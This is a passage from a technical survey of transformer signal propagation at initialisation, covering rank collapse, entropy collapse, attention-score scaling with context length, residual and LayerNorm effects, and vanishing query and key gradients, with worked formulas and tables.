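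The approximation fails for large scores. When v exceeds ln T, it gives Y above 1, which is impossible for positive weights that add up to 1. The average of e^(2a) then comes mostly from scores so large that a row of T tokens almost never contains one. The same difference between the mean and the typical value caused the dispute over the finite-width edge of chaos.

### Rank collapse in pure attention

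In *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021), the authors removed the residual connections and the feedforward layers from a transformer and asked what attention alone does to a sequence. They measured how far the matrix of token vectors is from a matrix with identical rows, which has rank one. Let r be this distance. Their theorem bounds one layer with a single head by

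r(ℓ+1) ≤ k r(ℓ)³

where k depends on the size of the weights and falls as the queries and keys get wider. Applying the bound L times raises r to the power 3^L, which is why they call the convergence doubly exponential. For k = 1 and r = 0.5, three layers give at most 0.125, 0.002 and 0.000000007.

If every token is a common vector plus a small deviation of size r, the parts of a score that do not involve both tokens' deviations are constant along a row or along a column. Softmax cancels those constant along a row, and those constant along a column give every query the same weights. Only the part quadratic in the deviations makes the rows of A differ. The output deviations are this difference, of order r², times the input deviations, of order r, which gives the cube. With fixed averaging matrices, the deviations shrink by a constant factor per layer. Dong and colleagues estimate that reducing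 the distance a thousandfold would take about a dozen layers in that case, but only two or three with attention.

The formulas for Y and Y_× lead to the same law. For q = 1 and c near 1 they give

1 − c_out ≈ σ_a² (1 − c)³ / T

and 1 − c is proportional to the squared distance between tokens, so cubing it also cubes the distance. In the example with 1,024 perpendicular tokens, rescaling the vectors to q = 1 after each layer, the similarity is 0.37 after one layer and 0.999 after two. After the third layer, 1 − c is about 10⁻¹².

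Multiple heads do not prevent the collapse. Dong and colleagues write the output of L layers with H heads as a sum over H^L paths, each of which takes one head per layer. Every path collapses, so the sum does too. Their theorem guarantees this only if the weights are small enough relative to the width, but in their experiments on standard architectures, pure attention collapsed well beyond this condition, both before and after training. With residual connections, some paths skip most layers and keep the tokens distinct. How similar the tokens become in a full transformer depends on the relative size of the skip and attention contributions, which is calculated in the next section.

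LayerNorm alone rescales each token vector but does not restore lost differences in direction. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) gives conditions under which LayerNorm leaves the dimension spanned by the differences between tokens exactly unchanged. The paper also proves that adding a residual connection to attention raises the rank of a rank-deficient token matrix for almost every input, and concludes that residual connections generically prevent collapse. This is true of exact rank but has limited practical value. Exact rank counts a direction however small the tokens' components along it are, so tokens with a similarity of 0.9999 can still form a matrix of full rank.

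### Longer contexts make one layer collapse more

Dong's result concerns depth, but the factor 1/T in Y shows that sequence length has a similar effect within a single layer. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls this rank collapse in width and explains it through the spectrum of the attention matrix. Because every row sums to 1, the matrix has an eigenvalue of 1 for the direction in which all tokens are the same. For random matrices with independent entries, the remaining eigenvalues lie within a disc whose radius shrinks as 1/√T. The layer therefore preserves what the tokens have in common and suppresses their differences, which it does more strongly in longer sequences.

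For independent scores of variance 1, the radius is √(e − 1)/√T, which is about 0.04 for 1,024 tokens and 0.004 for 100,000. Real attention scores are not independent, because they are computed from shared queries and keys. *Mind the Gap* finds that attention matrices in deeper layers often have several eigenvalues outside the disc.

### A row of attention as a Random Energy Model

Giorlandino and Goldt treat the limit in which the scores grow with the length of the sequence, which the other approximations miss. They use Bernard Derrida's Random Energy Model from 1981, which describes a system with a huge number of possible states, each with an independent Gaussian energy. The probability of a state is an exponential of its energy divided by the sum of all such exponentials, which is the softmax formula. Each token in a row of attention corresponds to a state, and its score corresponds to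 that state's energy.

In Derrida's model the variance of the energies is proportional to the logarithm of the number of states. Giorlandino and Goldt therefore set

σ_a² = β² ln T

and keep β fixed as T grows. A larger β means larger random query and key weights. The variance of the independent part of a score is now v = β² q(q − p) ln T.

Whether attention spreads out or concentrates depends on which tokens make up the denominator Z = Σ_s e^(a_ts). Write the independent part of a score as √v ζ, with ζ a standard Gaussian. The product of e^(√v ζ) and the Gaussian density is largest at ζ = √v, so the tokens near this value should contribute most to Z. A row contains about T e^(−v/2) of them. If v is below 2 ln T, this number is large, Z is close to its expected value, and no single token has a noticeable share. If v is above 2 ln T, the row almost certainly contains no such token. The largest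 ζ among T draws is only about √(2 ln T), and the few tokens near this maximum make up most of Z. Setting v = 2 ln T gives the critical scale

β_c = √(2 / (q(q − p)))

In the limit of infinite width and then infinite length, the participation ratio is

Y = 0 for β < β_c, and Y = 1 − β_c/β for β > β_c

Y_× tends to zero on both sides, because different rows choose different tokens. The similarity becomes

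c_out = c / [(1 − c) Y + c]

For q = 1, this is 1 below the critical scale and c / (1 − √(2(1 − c))/β) above it.

For perpendicular tokens with q = 1, β_c is √2 ≈ 1.41. In a sequence of 1,024 tokens, scores with variance 1 give β = 1/√(ln 1,024) ≈ 0.38, and they would need a standard deviation of 3.7 to reach β_c. According to Giorlandino and Goldt, β is only about 0.02 at the default initialisation of a BERT-style model, a transformer that reads a whole text at once.

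The table gives the long-sequence predictions for q = 1 and an input similarity of 0.1, where β_c is 1.49. The standard deviations are for 1,024 tokens.

| β | Standard deviation of scores | Y | Tokens attended to (1/Y) | c after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 1.0 | 0 | very many | 1 |
| 1.49 | 3.9 | 0 | very many | 1 |
| 1.80 | 4.7 | 0.17 | about 6 | 0.39 |
| 2.83 | 7.5 | 0.47 | about 2 | 0.19 |
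| 10 | 26 | 0.85 | about 1 | 0.12 |

At β = 2.83, the layer raises the similarity between tokens only from 0.1 to 0.19, so they stay nearly as distinct as before. Even above the threshold, one layer always increases similarity somewhat.

Giorlandino and Goldt derived Y with the replica method, which *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes as a heuristic from statistical physics. The counting argument gives the same threshold, and simulated rows of 100,000 scores agreed with the formula for Y except near the transition.

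The formula for c_out is less reliable for tokens that are already similar. It assumes that two rows concentrate on different tokens, but the probability that they share their top token falls only as roughly T^(−(1−c)/(1+c)). For c = 0.1 this is about T^(−0.82), and overlaps are rare. For c = 0.9 it is about T^(−0.05), so two similar queries often concentrate on the same token even in a very long sequence, and their outputs are more alike than the formula predicts.

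β_c also depends on the signal's size, because scores are products of two token vectors. For perpendicular tokens it is √2/q. If q grew to 4, the threshold would drop to 0.35, and weights that give unit-variance scores at q = 1 would push the layer across it. LayerNorm prevents this by fixing q at 1 before the queries and keys are computed.

### The crossover at half the critical scale

Real sequences are finite, and the transition in simulations with 1,024 tokens is gradual because of how the participation ratio Y behaves. Its numerator, Σ_s e^(2a_ts), contains doubled scores, so its main contributions come from tokens near ζ = 2√v. Such tokens exist only if 2√v is below √(2 ln T), which means β is below β_c/2. When β exceeds β_c/2, Z still stays close to its mean, but its fluctuations are no longer Gaussian, and the largest score determines the numerator of Y.

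At β_c/2 the participation ratio Y is of order 1/√T, or about 0.03 for 1,024 tokens. Between β_c/2 and β_c it still tends to zero as T grows, but very slowly. In a typical row, it falls as T^(−2(1 − β/β_c)²). At three quarters of β_c the exponent is −1/8, so reducing Y tenfold takes 100 million times as many tokens. For practical sequence lengths, attention therefore stops being mostly uniform near β_c/2. With 1,024 perpendicular tokens, the crossover from β_c/2 to β_c covers score standard deviations from about 1.9 to 3.7.

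### Entropy collapse

Large query and key weights prevent rank collapse, but above β_c each token attends to a handful of others, and the random matrices W_Q and W_K determine which ones before the network has learned anything about the text. Giorlandino and Goldt identify this state with entropy collapse, which Zhai and colleagues described in 2023 as a source of unstable training. The entropy in question is the Shannon entropy of a row of attention weights, −Σ_s A_ts ln A_ts. It is ln T for uniform weights over T tokens, or 6.9 for 1,024 tokens, and 0 when one token has all the weight.

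Giorlandino and Goldt trained transformers with one attention layer and one head to fill in missing words in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The networks differed only in the initial β. With small β, the entropy of the attention matrix's rows changed during training and the test loss fell. With large β, the entropy quickly dropped to near zero and the loss remained high. A learning rate five times smaller partly relieved the problem, so the concentrated state is not a strict barrier, but Giorlandino and Goldt say that escaping it could still take impractically long.

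Residual connections keep tokens distinct by carrying each token's own vector past the attention layer, but they cannot repair entropy collapse because they do not change which tokens the layer selects. Giorlandino and Goldt therefore recommend a β below β_c, with residual connections strong enough to offset the averaging. Small scores, however, shrink the gradients of the query and key weights, a problem discussed in a later section.

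### Why long contexts call for larger scores

Because the critical score variance grows with ln T, a model with fixed scores drifts toward uniform attention as its context gets longer. Several language models counter this by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with context length. Chen and colleagues list a factor proportional to ln T for Qwen, SSMax and SWAN-GPT, and (ln T)² for YaRN, a method for extending the context of an existing model. The random-weight theory gives a factor of only √(ln T).

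Chen and colleagues explain the larger factor with a simplified model in which W_Q, W_K and W_V are all the identity matrix. The score of two tokens is then their similarity times a factor γ ln T. Suppose that every pair has similarity c. Token t has score γ ln T for itself and cγ ln T for each of the others, so the denominator of the softmax is

T^γ + (T − 1) T^(cγ)

A token's own term is as large as the other tokens' terms combined when γ = 1/(1 − c). Below this threshold, the attention weights are uniform, and without a residual connection the output similarity tends to 1. Above it, each token attends only to itself, and the similarity stays at c. At the threshold, the similarity tends to 4c/(1 + 3c), which is 0.31 for c = 0.1.

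The two theories scale the scores by different factors because they space the top scores differently. In the random-weight theory, the largest of T Gaussian scores with variance 1 is about √(2 ln T) above the average. Multiplying the scores by √(ln T) makes this gap proportional to ln T, which is what one token needs to offset T competing tokens. In Chen's model, the gap between the best score and the rest is a fixed number, so the factor must be proportional to ln T.

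In the extreme case where all pairs of tokens are equally similar, attention switches directly from averaging all tokens to each token attending only to itself. Chen and colleagues also consider the case where each token has a group of close relatives. For example, if each of 1,024 tokens has similarity 0.8 with 32 others and 0.1 with the rest, then at γ = 1.5 it puts about 79% of its weight on the 32 relatives, 20% on itself and 2% on the remaining 991 tokens. The theory predicts such selective attention for γ between about 0.7 and 2.5 when the number of relatives grows as √T. In this range the layer picks out tokens by content, which neither uniform attention nor concentration on random tokens can do.

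The model supports ln T scaling for layers whose queries and keys reflect the similarity of tokens, as they may in a trained network. It does not describe random initial weights, for which √(ln T) remains the critical scale. Chen and colleagues tested the model only on a single layer with artificial Gaussian tokens. The transition was sharp at width 512 and blurred at width 2, where the similarities between pairs vary widely. They also present the result as a justification for YaRN, but YaRN's factor of (ln T)² grows faster than the critical one. In their model, this factor would make every token attend only to itself once T is large enough, though a small constant in front of it could delay this beyond the lengths in use.

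## Token similarity through a deep transformer

A transformer block combines attention with residual connections, LayerNorm and a small fully connected network, the MLP. Each component updates the two numbers that describe the sequence, the variance q and the overlap p. Applying these updates in order, block after block, predicts how similar the tokens are at any depth.

### The block as updates of q and p

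Giorlandino and Goldt write the update for a post-norm block in six steps. The strength α of the residual connection around attention is the factor that multiplies the old token vector before the layer's output is added to it.

1. Attention turns q into σ_v²[p + (q − p)Y] and p into σ_v²p, where Y is the participation ratio of the attention weights.
2. The residual connection adds α² times the old q and α² times the old p.
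3. LayerNorm divides both numbers by q, so q becomes 1 and p becomes c.
4. The MLP multiplies each token by a random matrix, applies ReLU and multiplies by a second random matrix. The first matrix gives q₁ = σ_w²q + σ_b² and p₁ = σ_w²p + σ_b². The rest gives q₂ = (σ_w²/2)q₁ + σ_b² and p₂ = (σ_w²/2)q₁ f(p₁/q₁) + σ_b², where f is the ReLU similarity map.
5. The second residual connection adds its own squared strength times the values from before the MLP.
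6. LayerNorm rescales again.

The residual terms simply add, as in fully connected residual networks, because the cross terms average to zero.

The table shows one block with input similarity 0.10, uniform attention (Y = 0), residual strengths of 1, σ_v² = 1, σ_w² = 2 and no biases.

| After | q | p | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| input | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| attention | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| residual connection | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
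| LayerNorm | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| MLP | 2 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| residual connection | 3 | 1.01 | 0.34 |
| LayerNorm | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Attention outputs the same vector for every token, but that vector is short because nearly perpendicular vectors mostly cancel when averaged, so the similarity rises only to 0.18. Over the next four blocks, it reaches 0.58, 0.76, 0.87 and 0.94. As the tokens align, their average gets longer and pulls them together more strongly.

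Under uniform attention, steps 1 and 2 reduce to one rule: the ratio c/(1 − c) grows by the factor

1 + σ_v²/α²

whatever the value of c. In the example the ratio doubles from 1/9 to 2/9, which is c = 2/11. When c is close to 1, the rule says that attention halves 1 − c in every block. The ReLU MLP cannot undo this, since the slope of f at c = 1 is exactly 1.

### When all pairs of tokens look alike

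Two numbers can describe a sequence of T tokens only if every token has the same q and every pair the same p. Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, justify this assumption by symmetry. Attention without a mask treats all positions alike, so if the assumption holds at a layer's input, it also holds in expectation at the layer's output.

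Real text breaks the symmetry at the input. Two copies of the same word, for instance, share an embedding and differ only in the vector that encodes their position. To test whether the symmetry returns, Cowsik and colleagues split the tokens into two groups, with overlap 0.75 within a group and 0.5 between groups. The ratio of the two overlaps approached 1 with depth, but this is limited evidence, because any network that makes all tokens parallel also brings the ratio to 1. Better support comes from simulations with 256 tokens in 16 layers of width 64, where the predicted q and c closely followed the measured averages. Individual pairs scattered considerably, and in the later layers 1 − c looked log-normal, the distribution that a product of many random factors produces.

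Language models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so positions are no longer equivalent. If attention is uniform, the input tokens are perpendicular, and there is no residual connection, token t becomes the average of the first t input vectors. Its similarity to a later token t′ is then √(t/t′). For example, the similarity is 0.1 between tokens 1 and 100, and about 0.95 between tokens 900 and 1,000.

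When the inputs share a common direction, late tokens regain the symmetry. With an input similarity of 0.1, tokens 100 and 200 have an output similarity of 0.98, because each has averaged enough vectors for the common part to dominate. Token 1 attends only to itself, and its similarity to token 100 is 0.33.

Giorlandino and Goldt measured the effect in a causal post-norm transformer with 50 layers, on sequences of about 200 tokens. The similarity followed the two-number theory with little scatter for the last 50 tokens, but not for the first 50. In a causal model, rank collapse therefore happens in the later part of a long sequence.

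### Attention attracts tokens and the MLP can repel them

With a ReLU MLP, tokens always converge eventually. A tanh MLP can push them apart, and the outcome depends on whether this effect is stronger than the one drawing them together.

Cowsik and colleagues studied pre-norm blocks in which the branch has strength τ and the residual connection √(1 − τ²), for attention and MLP alike. This choice keeps q from growing without limit. Consider tokens that are already nearly parallel. Attention's output hardly differs from token to token, so the squared distance q − p keeps only the part that the residual connection carries, a fraction 1 − τ². If the MLP multiplies small squared distances between its normalised inputs by D, the MLP step multiplies q − p by 1 − τ² + τ²D/q, where q is the variance just before that step. At the fixed point of q, one block therefore multiplies 1 − c by

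(1 − τ²)(1 − τ² + τ²D/q)

The logarithm of this factor is the angle exponent λ_a. If λ_a is negative, the tokens collapse onto one direction exponentially fast, while if it is positive, nearly parallel tokens separate and settle at a similarity below 1. These cases correspond to the ordered and chaotic phases of a plain network, but describe tokens of one sequence. On the boundary between them, where λ_a = 0, 1 − c falls only as 1/depth.

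For τ² = 1/8, the factor equals 1 when D/q is about 2.14. To offset the effect of attention, the MLP must more than double the normalised squared distance, which requires an MLP that would be chaotic on its own. In the experiments at this τ, the collapsed state was stable for σ_w below about 2, and at σ_w = 5 the tokens reached a stable similarity below 1.

A second exponent, the gradient exponent λ_g, is the rate per layer at which the squared Jacobian from input to output grows. In a plain network the two exponents would change sign together, but in a transformer they change sign at different points. Attention removes differences between tokens but passes on a perturbation that all tokens share, and gradients can also propagate through this shared perturbation. Gradients therefore begin to explode at a smaller σ_w than tokens need to begin separating. Vanishing and exploding gradients can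 each occur with either collapsing or separating tokens, so a transformer has four phases where a plain network has two.

When τ is small, the two boundaries are close together, each block changes little, and both exponents are near zero. Cowsik and colleagues take this to explain the usual choice of τ ≈ 1/√L.

The symmetric theory does not apply with a causal mask, so the exponents were measured numerically. Both tended to be larger than without the mask, which moved both boundaries to smaller σ_w and τ but left their general arrangement unchanged.

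### Two exponents against the final test loss

An obvious conjecture is that a transformer trains best where both exponents are zero. Cowsik and colleagues tested this on Food-101, which contains photographs of dishes in 101 categories. They resized each image to 128 × 128 pixels, cut it into patches of 16 × 16 and turned each patch into a token of width 64. The network had 16 layers, one attention head per layer and a tanh MLP. They varied τ up to 0.95 and σ_w from 0.2 to 4, trained each network for 15 epochs using Adam with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and recorded the test loss.

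The lowest test loss formed a V with its tip near zero when plotted against either exponent. Many networks with one exponent near zero still had a high loss, so having only one near zero was not enough. The researchers then fitted the loss as a constant plus the larger of the two exponents' absolute values, after multiplying each by a fitted weight. The loss rose steadily with this quantity up to ln 101 ≈ 4.6, the loss from guessing uniformly among the categories. They call the fit excellent but give no number for its quality.

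Two numbers computed before training thus capture most of the information that τ and σ_w give about this network's final performance. The paper's claim that both conditions are "necessary and sufficient" is less certain. All networks had the same depth, width, data set and learning rate. Networks away from the boundary might have needed a different learning rate, as deep chaotic plain networks do, and in that case part of the V would be due to the optimiser settings.

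### How strong the residual connection must be

Giorlandino and Goldt used the block update to draw a trainability diagram for a 60-layer post-norm BERT-style transformer, with α on one axis and β, the scale of the query and key weights, on the other. Entropy collapse occurs at any α when β exceeds a threshold β_c. This threshold is lowest in the first layer, where the tokens are still perpendicular, so its value there, √2, applies to the whole network. Below that threshold, α must be large enough to prevent rank collapse over the 60 layers.

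The test networks had width 600 and six heads, and their task was to fill in missing words in TinyStories. At the default β of about 0.02, with σ_v² = σ_w² = 0.2 and very small biases, the 60-layer network trained at α = 1.5 and α = 2 but failed at α = 1, the usual strength. The test for entropy collapse used a network of only 12 layers at β = 1.8, so that rank collapse could not be the cause, and training failed at all three values of α.

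The rule for c/(1 − c) explains the first result. Over 60 layers, attention multiplies this ratio by about 56,000 at α = 1, 165 at α = 1.5 and 19 at α = 2. Iterating the whole block update, including the MLP, from perpendicular tokens gives final similarities of about 0.9995, 0.93 and 0.73, respectively. The network with 0.93 still learned, so a network can train even when its tokens are far from perpendicular, and the border of the collapsed region is gradual. The runs test only a few points of the diagram, for one epoch and at a single learning rate, so they confirm its regions but not the exact position of the lines between them.

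By the same rule, the ratio grows by about e^(Lσ_v²/α²) over L layers, so the minimum α must increase as √L to hold that growth fixed. In a post-norm block, a LayerNorm follows each sum, so multiplying the residual connection by α has the same effect on the similarity as dividing the branch by α. The minimum residual strength is thus the transformer's version of the 1/√L branch scaling used in residual networks. This estimate includes only attention. The ReLU MLPs also increase the similarity in every block, which raises the minimum α further.

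Giorlandino and Goldt also reproduced the tanh transition. With an attention residual strength of 6, σ_b² = 0.1 and σ_w = 2.5, the similarity stayed below 1 over 200 layers. They do not recommend relying on this effect, because an MLP in the chaotic phase makes gradients explode.

### Pre-norm against post-norm

In a pre-norm block the residual stream keeps growing, as it does without attention, so each new branch has a smaller relative effect. With the settings of the worked example, each block adds c to q through attention and 2 through the MLP. The table compares token similarity at several depths, starting from a similarity of 0.10.

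| Blocks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Pre-norm | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

With post-norm, the token similarity c after 60 blocks differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁸, too little for double-precision arithmetic to distinguish it from 1. With pre-norm, c approaches 1 as a power law instead of exponentially. At large depth, q grows by 3 per block, and attention in block ℓ closes about 1/(3ℓ) of the remaining gap 1 − c. The gap therefore falls as ℓ^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many blocks.

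Giorlandino and Goldt made the same comparison with unit residuals and found that collapse sets in much later for pre-norm. They connect this to the 2020 observation by Xiong and colleagues that pre-norm makes deep transformers more stable in training. The calculation covers only the forward signal at initialisation, so it can explain at most part of that stability.

Post-norm does not slow collapse in this example. The outputs of uniform attention and of a ReLU MLP without biases scale in proportion to their inputs, so removing every LayerNorm would leave the sequence 0.34, 0.58, 0.76 unchanged.

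### What LayerNorm does to rank collapse

Published statements about LayerNorm and collapse seem to contradict one another, mainly because they refer to different quantities and different networks.

The oldest claim comes from Dong and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that LayerNorm "plays no role". They represent it as another matrix multiplying the token matrix and note that this cannot raise the rank. Their formula rescales each feature across the tokens, whereas LayerNorm rescales each token across its features. Their conclusion about rank still holds, since rescaling the rows of a matrix cannot raise its rank either.

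Cirrincione's theorem that LayerNorm also leaves the dimension of the token differences unchanged requires that no linear combination of the tokens equals the vector of ones. This condition fails in a common case. If 1,024 tokens of width 768 span all 768 dimensions, some combination equals that vector, and subtracting the mean reduces the dimension to 767. The loss is negligible in practice.

Token similarity is separate from rank. Rescaling a token does not change its direction, and in a wide layer the mean that LayerNorm subtracts is close to zero, so a single LayerNorm on the stream leaves c almost unchanged. Its effect on c comes from how it weights later branches, as in the pre-norm calculation.

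In networks without attention, LayerNorm can prevent collapse outright. Cirrincione attributes this result to Joudaki and colleagues (2023). A plain ReLU network with LayerNorm on the activations shows one way it can happen. LayerNorm removes the common offset of the activations, and the similarity map becomes

(f(c) − 1/π) / (1 − 1/π)

This map sends 0 to 0 and has slope 1.47 at c = 1, so nearly parallel signals separate and eventually become perpendicular. One layer lowers an input similarity of 0.9 to 0.87, whereas a layer of the plain ReLU network would raise it to 0.91. A standard transformer lacks this mechanism because it applies LayerNorm to the residual stream, not to the ReLU activations inside the MLP.

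Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that pure masked attention still collapses exponentially and that sparse or local masks reduce the rate. Cirrincione cites them for the claim that LayerNorm slows collapse under masks, but Wu and colleagues attribute the slowing to the masks themselves.

With uniform attention weights and no mask, one layer makes all tokens equal. Under a causal mask, the first token never changes and the second moves halfway toward it in every layer, so the collapse is still exponential but takes many layers. If each token averages only itself and its two neighbours on a ring of 1,024 tokens, the slowest-decaying pattern of differences between tokens keeps 99.999% of its size per layer and needs about 80,000 layers to shrink by a factor of e.

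Wu and colleagues prove that attention with LayerNorm still collapses exponentially for certain classes of value matrices. They also conclude that attention with LayerNorm is a much richer dynamical system than attention alone, so LayerNorm does have an effect. Across these results, LayerNorm cannot restore lost rank, but its position in the network can determine how fast the tokens align.

### Depth as continuous time

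When each block changes the tokens only slightly, a differential equation can replace the layer-by-layer updates. *Homogenized Transformers* (Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet, 2026) derives this equation for a transformer with only attention and post-norm residual connections, and with new random weights in every layer and head. Each layer adds η times the average output of H heads to the residual stream.

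If the weights have mean zero, the contributions of successive layers point in random directions and add up like the steps of a random walk. Their total effect depends on

t = η²L/H

which serves as the time variable. With η = 1/L and one head, t is 1/L, and a deep network leaves the tokens almost where they were. With η = 1/√L, t stays at 1 for any depth. More heads slow the evolution here because the model averages the heads, so their independent outputs partly cancel. In the usual design, where the size of the layer's output does not depend on the number of heads, H would drop out.

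For wide networks in which all pairs of tokens start with equal similarity, Koubbi and colleagues prove that every pair stays close to the solution of

dc/dt = (1 − c)(c + Y_× − cY)

where Y_× is the average overlap between the attention weights of two different tokens. The block update gives the same equation when one expands it for a small step. Under uniform attention in a long sequence, both Y and Y_× vanish, which leaves the logistic equation dc/dt = c(1 − c). Its solution multiplies c/(1 − c) by e^t, the continuous form of the rule 1 + σ_v²/α² per block. The 60-layer BERT-type networks correspond to times of about 12 for α = 1, 5.3 for α = 1.5 and 3 for α = 2, and raising c from 0.01 to 0.99 takes a time of 9.2.

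The similarity always increases under this equation, since Y is below 1 whenever there are at least two tokens. Tokens cluster even when each layer has independent weights, because all tokens in a layer pass through the same random matrices and so receive similar random updates. This had been unclear from earlier mathematical work, which showed clustering in models that repeat the same weights in every layer.

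Tokens collapse more slowly when attention is concentrated. With Y = 0.5 and Y_× near zero, c grows at half the uniform rate. Koubbi and colleagues show that, with infinitely many tokens and a score multiplier that grows faster than the square of the width, the similarity of two tokens barely changes until t is of the order of the width. Their proof assumes that the tokens stay spread out over all directions, which they consider plausible but do not prove. Attention this concentrated is also already in entropy collapse, so it has the drawback that Giorlandino and Goldt identified.

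Koubbi and colleagues expect that MLPs would fit easily into the same framework as extra drift or noise. Adding them could still change the conclusion, because attention alone can only delay the alignment of tokens, whereas the tanh MLPs of Cowsik and colleagues reversed it.

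## Gradients through attention and LayerNorm

In a plain network, the error for one input depends on that input alone. In a transformer, each output token is a weighted average over the whole sequence, so the error at one position flows back to every other position. The gradient also flows through the attention weights, because they depend on the tokens.

### Two paths through an attention layer

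An attention layer computes y_t = Σ_s A_ts W_V x_s. Change the token vectors by small amounts dx_s. The output then changes by

dy_t = Σ_s A_ts W_V dx_s + Σ_s dA_ts W_V x_s

The first sum is the value path, in which the layer averages the changed tokens with fixed weights. The second is the score path, in which the weights change but the tokens being averaged stay fixed.

The softmax function has the derivative

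∂A_ts/∂a_tr = A_ts (δ_sr − A_tr)

where δ_sr is 1 if s = r and 0 otherwise. A weight therefore rises only if its own score rises by more than the average score of the row. Write m_t for that average change, Σ_r A_tr da_tr, and x̄_t for the average token, Σ_s A_ts x_s. The score path becomes

W_V Σ_s A_ts (da_ts − m_t)(x_s − x̄_t)

This is a covariance between the changes in the scores and the token vectors. It is zero if all scores in the row change by the same amount, and also if all tokens are equal, because reweighting an average of identical vectors has no effect.

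### How gradients couple the positions

Going backward along the value path, token s receives the error Σ_t A_ts W_Vᵀ δ_t. If the attention weights are uniform, every position receives the same vector, W_Vᵀ times the average error. Let g be the mean square of the errors and γ the mean product of the errors at two different positions. The value path then delivers a mean square of

σ_v² [g/T + (1 − 1/T) γ]

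If the errors at different positions are uncorrelated, γ is zero and averaging over 196 tokens leaves only σ_v²g/196. If all positions have the same error, γ equals g and attention passes back the full σ_v²g. Attention therefore passes back mainly the part of the error that the positions share.

The score path can be compared with the value path in the same way. For normalised tokens, nearly uniform weights and unrelated errors, the ratio of their squared contributions is about

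σ_a² [(1 − c)² (1 + T/N) + (1 − c)]

where σ_a² is the score variance at q = 1. The part with (1 − c)² comes from changing a token's query and the other part from changing its key. With σ_a² = 1, perpendicular tokens, 1,024 positions and width 768, the ratio is about 3, so the score path is the larger one. At a similarity of 0.9 it drops to about 0.12. A standard vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, has σ_a² ≈ 0.09 and 196 tokens, and at c = 0.5 the ratio is about 0.08. The value path therefore usually dominates at initialisation, either because the scores are small or because the tokens are already alike.

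Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, derived an upper bound on the layer's Jacobian with the same two parts, one that depends on the covariance of the tokens and one that does not. When the errors at different positions are unrelated, both paths are small compared with the residual connection, which passes each position's error back unchanged.

### Why parallel tokens stop the queries and keys from learning

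The query and key matrices affect the output only through the attention scores. If all tokens are identical, changing the scores does not change the output, and Noci and colleagues proved that the gradients with respect to W_Q and W_K are then exactly zero under uniform attention. The value matrix still receives a gradient, because changing it changes the output vector that all tokens share.

For tokens that are merely similar, they modelled the sequence as Gaussian vectors with equal similarity c. With weight variances of 1/N, the expected squared derivatives of the layer's output are

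- with respect to W_V: q N² [1 + (T − 1) c]
- with respect to W_Q: q³ N (N + T) (1 − c)² (T − 1)/T

The factor (1 − c)² reflects the two conditions on the covariance, that the scores in a row must respond differently and that the tokens they weight must differ. The table gives the values of both formulas at q = 1 and T = N = 512, in units of N².

| Similarity c | Value weights | Query weights |
|---|---|---|
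| 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 52 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 257 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 461 | 0.02 |

At c = 0.9, the squared gradient of the value weights is about 23,000 times that of the query weights. This ratio also depends on the signal's size q, because the value gradient is linear in q and the query gradient is cubic. LayerNorm removes this dependence by fixing q at 1.

The first layer's tokens are still distinct, so its queries and keys can learn and may then restore diversity in later layers. Noci and colleagues consider this possibility, but in their translation experiments it was harder for deeper post-norm networks to escape collapse unless the residual branches had small initial weights.

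They also suggest that the imbalance explains why transformers usually need Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. To test this, they trained a translation model with six encoder and six decoder blocks using plain SGD, and measured BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. The post-norm model reached 31.4. Removing LayerNorm and scaling the branches by 1/√L gave 32.8, and also multiplying the attention scores by a tuned factor gave 35.7, against 35.4 for post-norm with Adam. The gain from the tuned factor is the relevant one, because the factor directly controls the size of the query and key gradients. They call the evidence preliminary, and other differences between Adam and SGD may also matter.

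### Long sequences make the gradients vanish for distinct tokens too

Uniform attention was an assumption in that calculation. Giorlandino and Goldt kept the actual weights and found a second way for the query and key gradients to vanish. For one row of attention at large width, the squared size of the token covariance is proportional to

(q − p)² [Y − 2Y₃ + Y²]

where Y is the participation ratio Σ_s A_ts² and Y₃ is the sum of the cubed weights, Σ_s A_ts³. If the weights are uniform, the bracket is about 1/T. If one token has all the weight, it is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, because a small change in the scores doesn't alter which token wins. (The published formula has p in place of one factor q − p in the last term. This appears to be a slip, since it would make the squared gradient negative in some cases, and it does not affect the threshold.)

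Below the critical scale β_c, both Y and Y₃ tend to zero as the sequence grows, so the query and key gradients vanish even if the tokens are perpendicular. At finite length the threshold is closer to β_c/2, where the participation ratio begins to rise. Giorlandino and Goldt measured the gradient of the loss with respect to W_Q for sequences of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and widths of 256 to 1,024. After rescaling for length and width, the curves coincided, and the gradient was close to zero below β ≈ 0.7, half the critical value of √2 for perpendicular tokens.

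The result takes the width to infinity before the sequence length. At finite width N, the overlaps between the T tokens fluctuate, so the per-token gradient factor 1/T becomes 1/T + 1/N in Noci's formula. With 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, this factor is about 1/4,000 instead of 1/100,000.

A small β gives the queries and keys almost no gradient, and a large one causes entropy collapse. Networks with β ≈ 0.02 still train if their residual connections are strong enough. Giorlandino and Goldt explain that, even in the first backward pass, the token embeddings receive a gradient through the skip connections, whatever the value of β. After the update, the overlap is no longer the same for every pair of tokens. The calculation assumes equal overlaps, so its conclusion no longer applies after the first step.

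The argument is plausible, but the experiments do not test it in isolation. The networks were finite, so their query gradients were small but not zero. The runs also used AdamW, a version of Adam that enlarges the updates to weights with small gradients. Either effect could have helped the queries and keys start learning.

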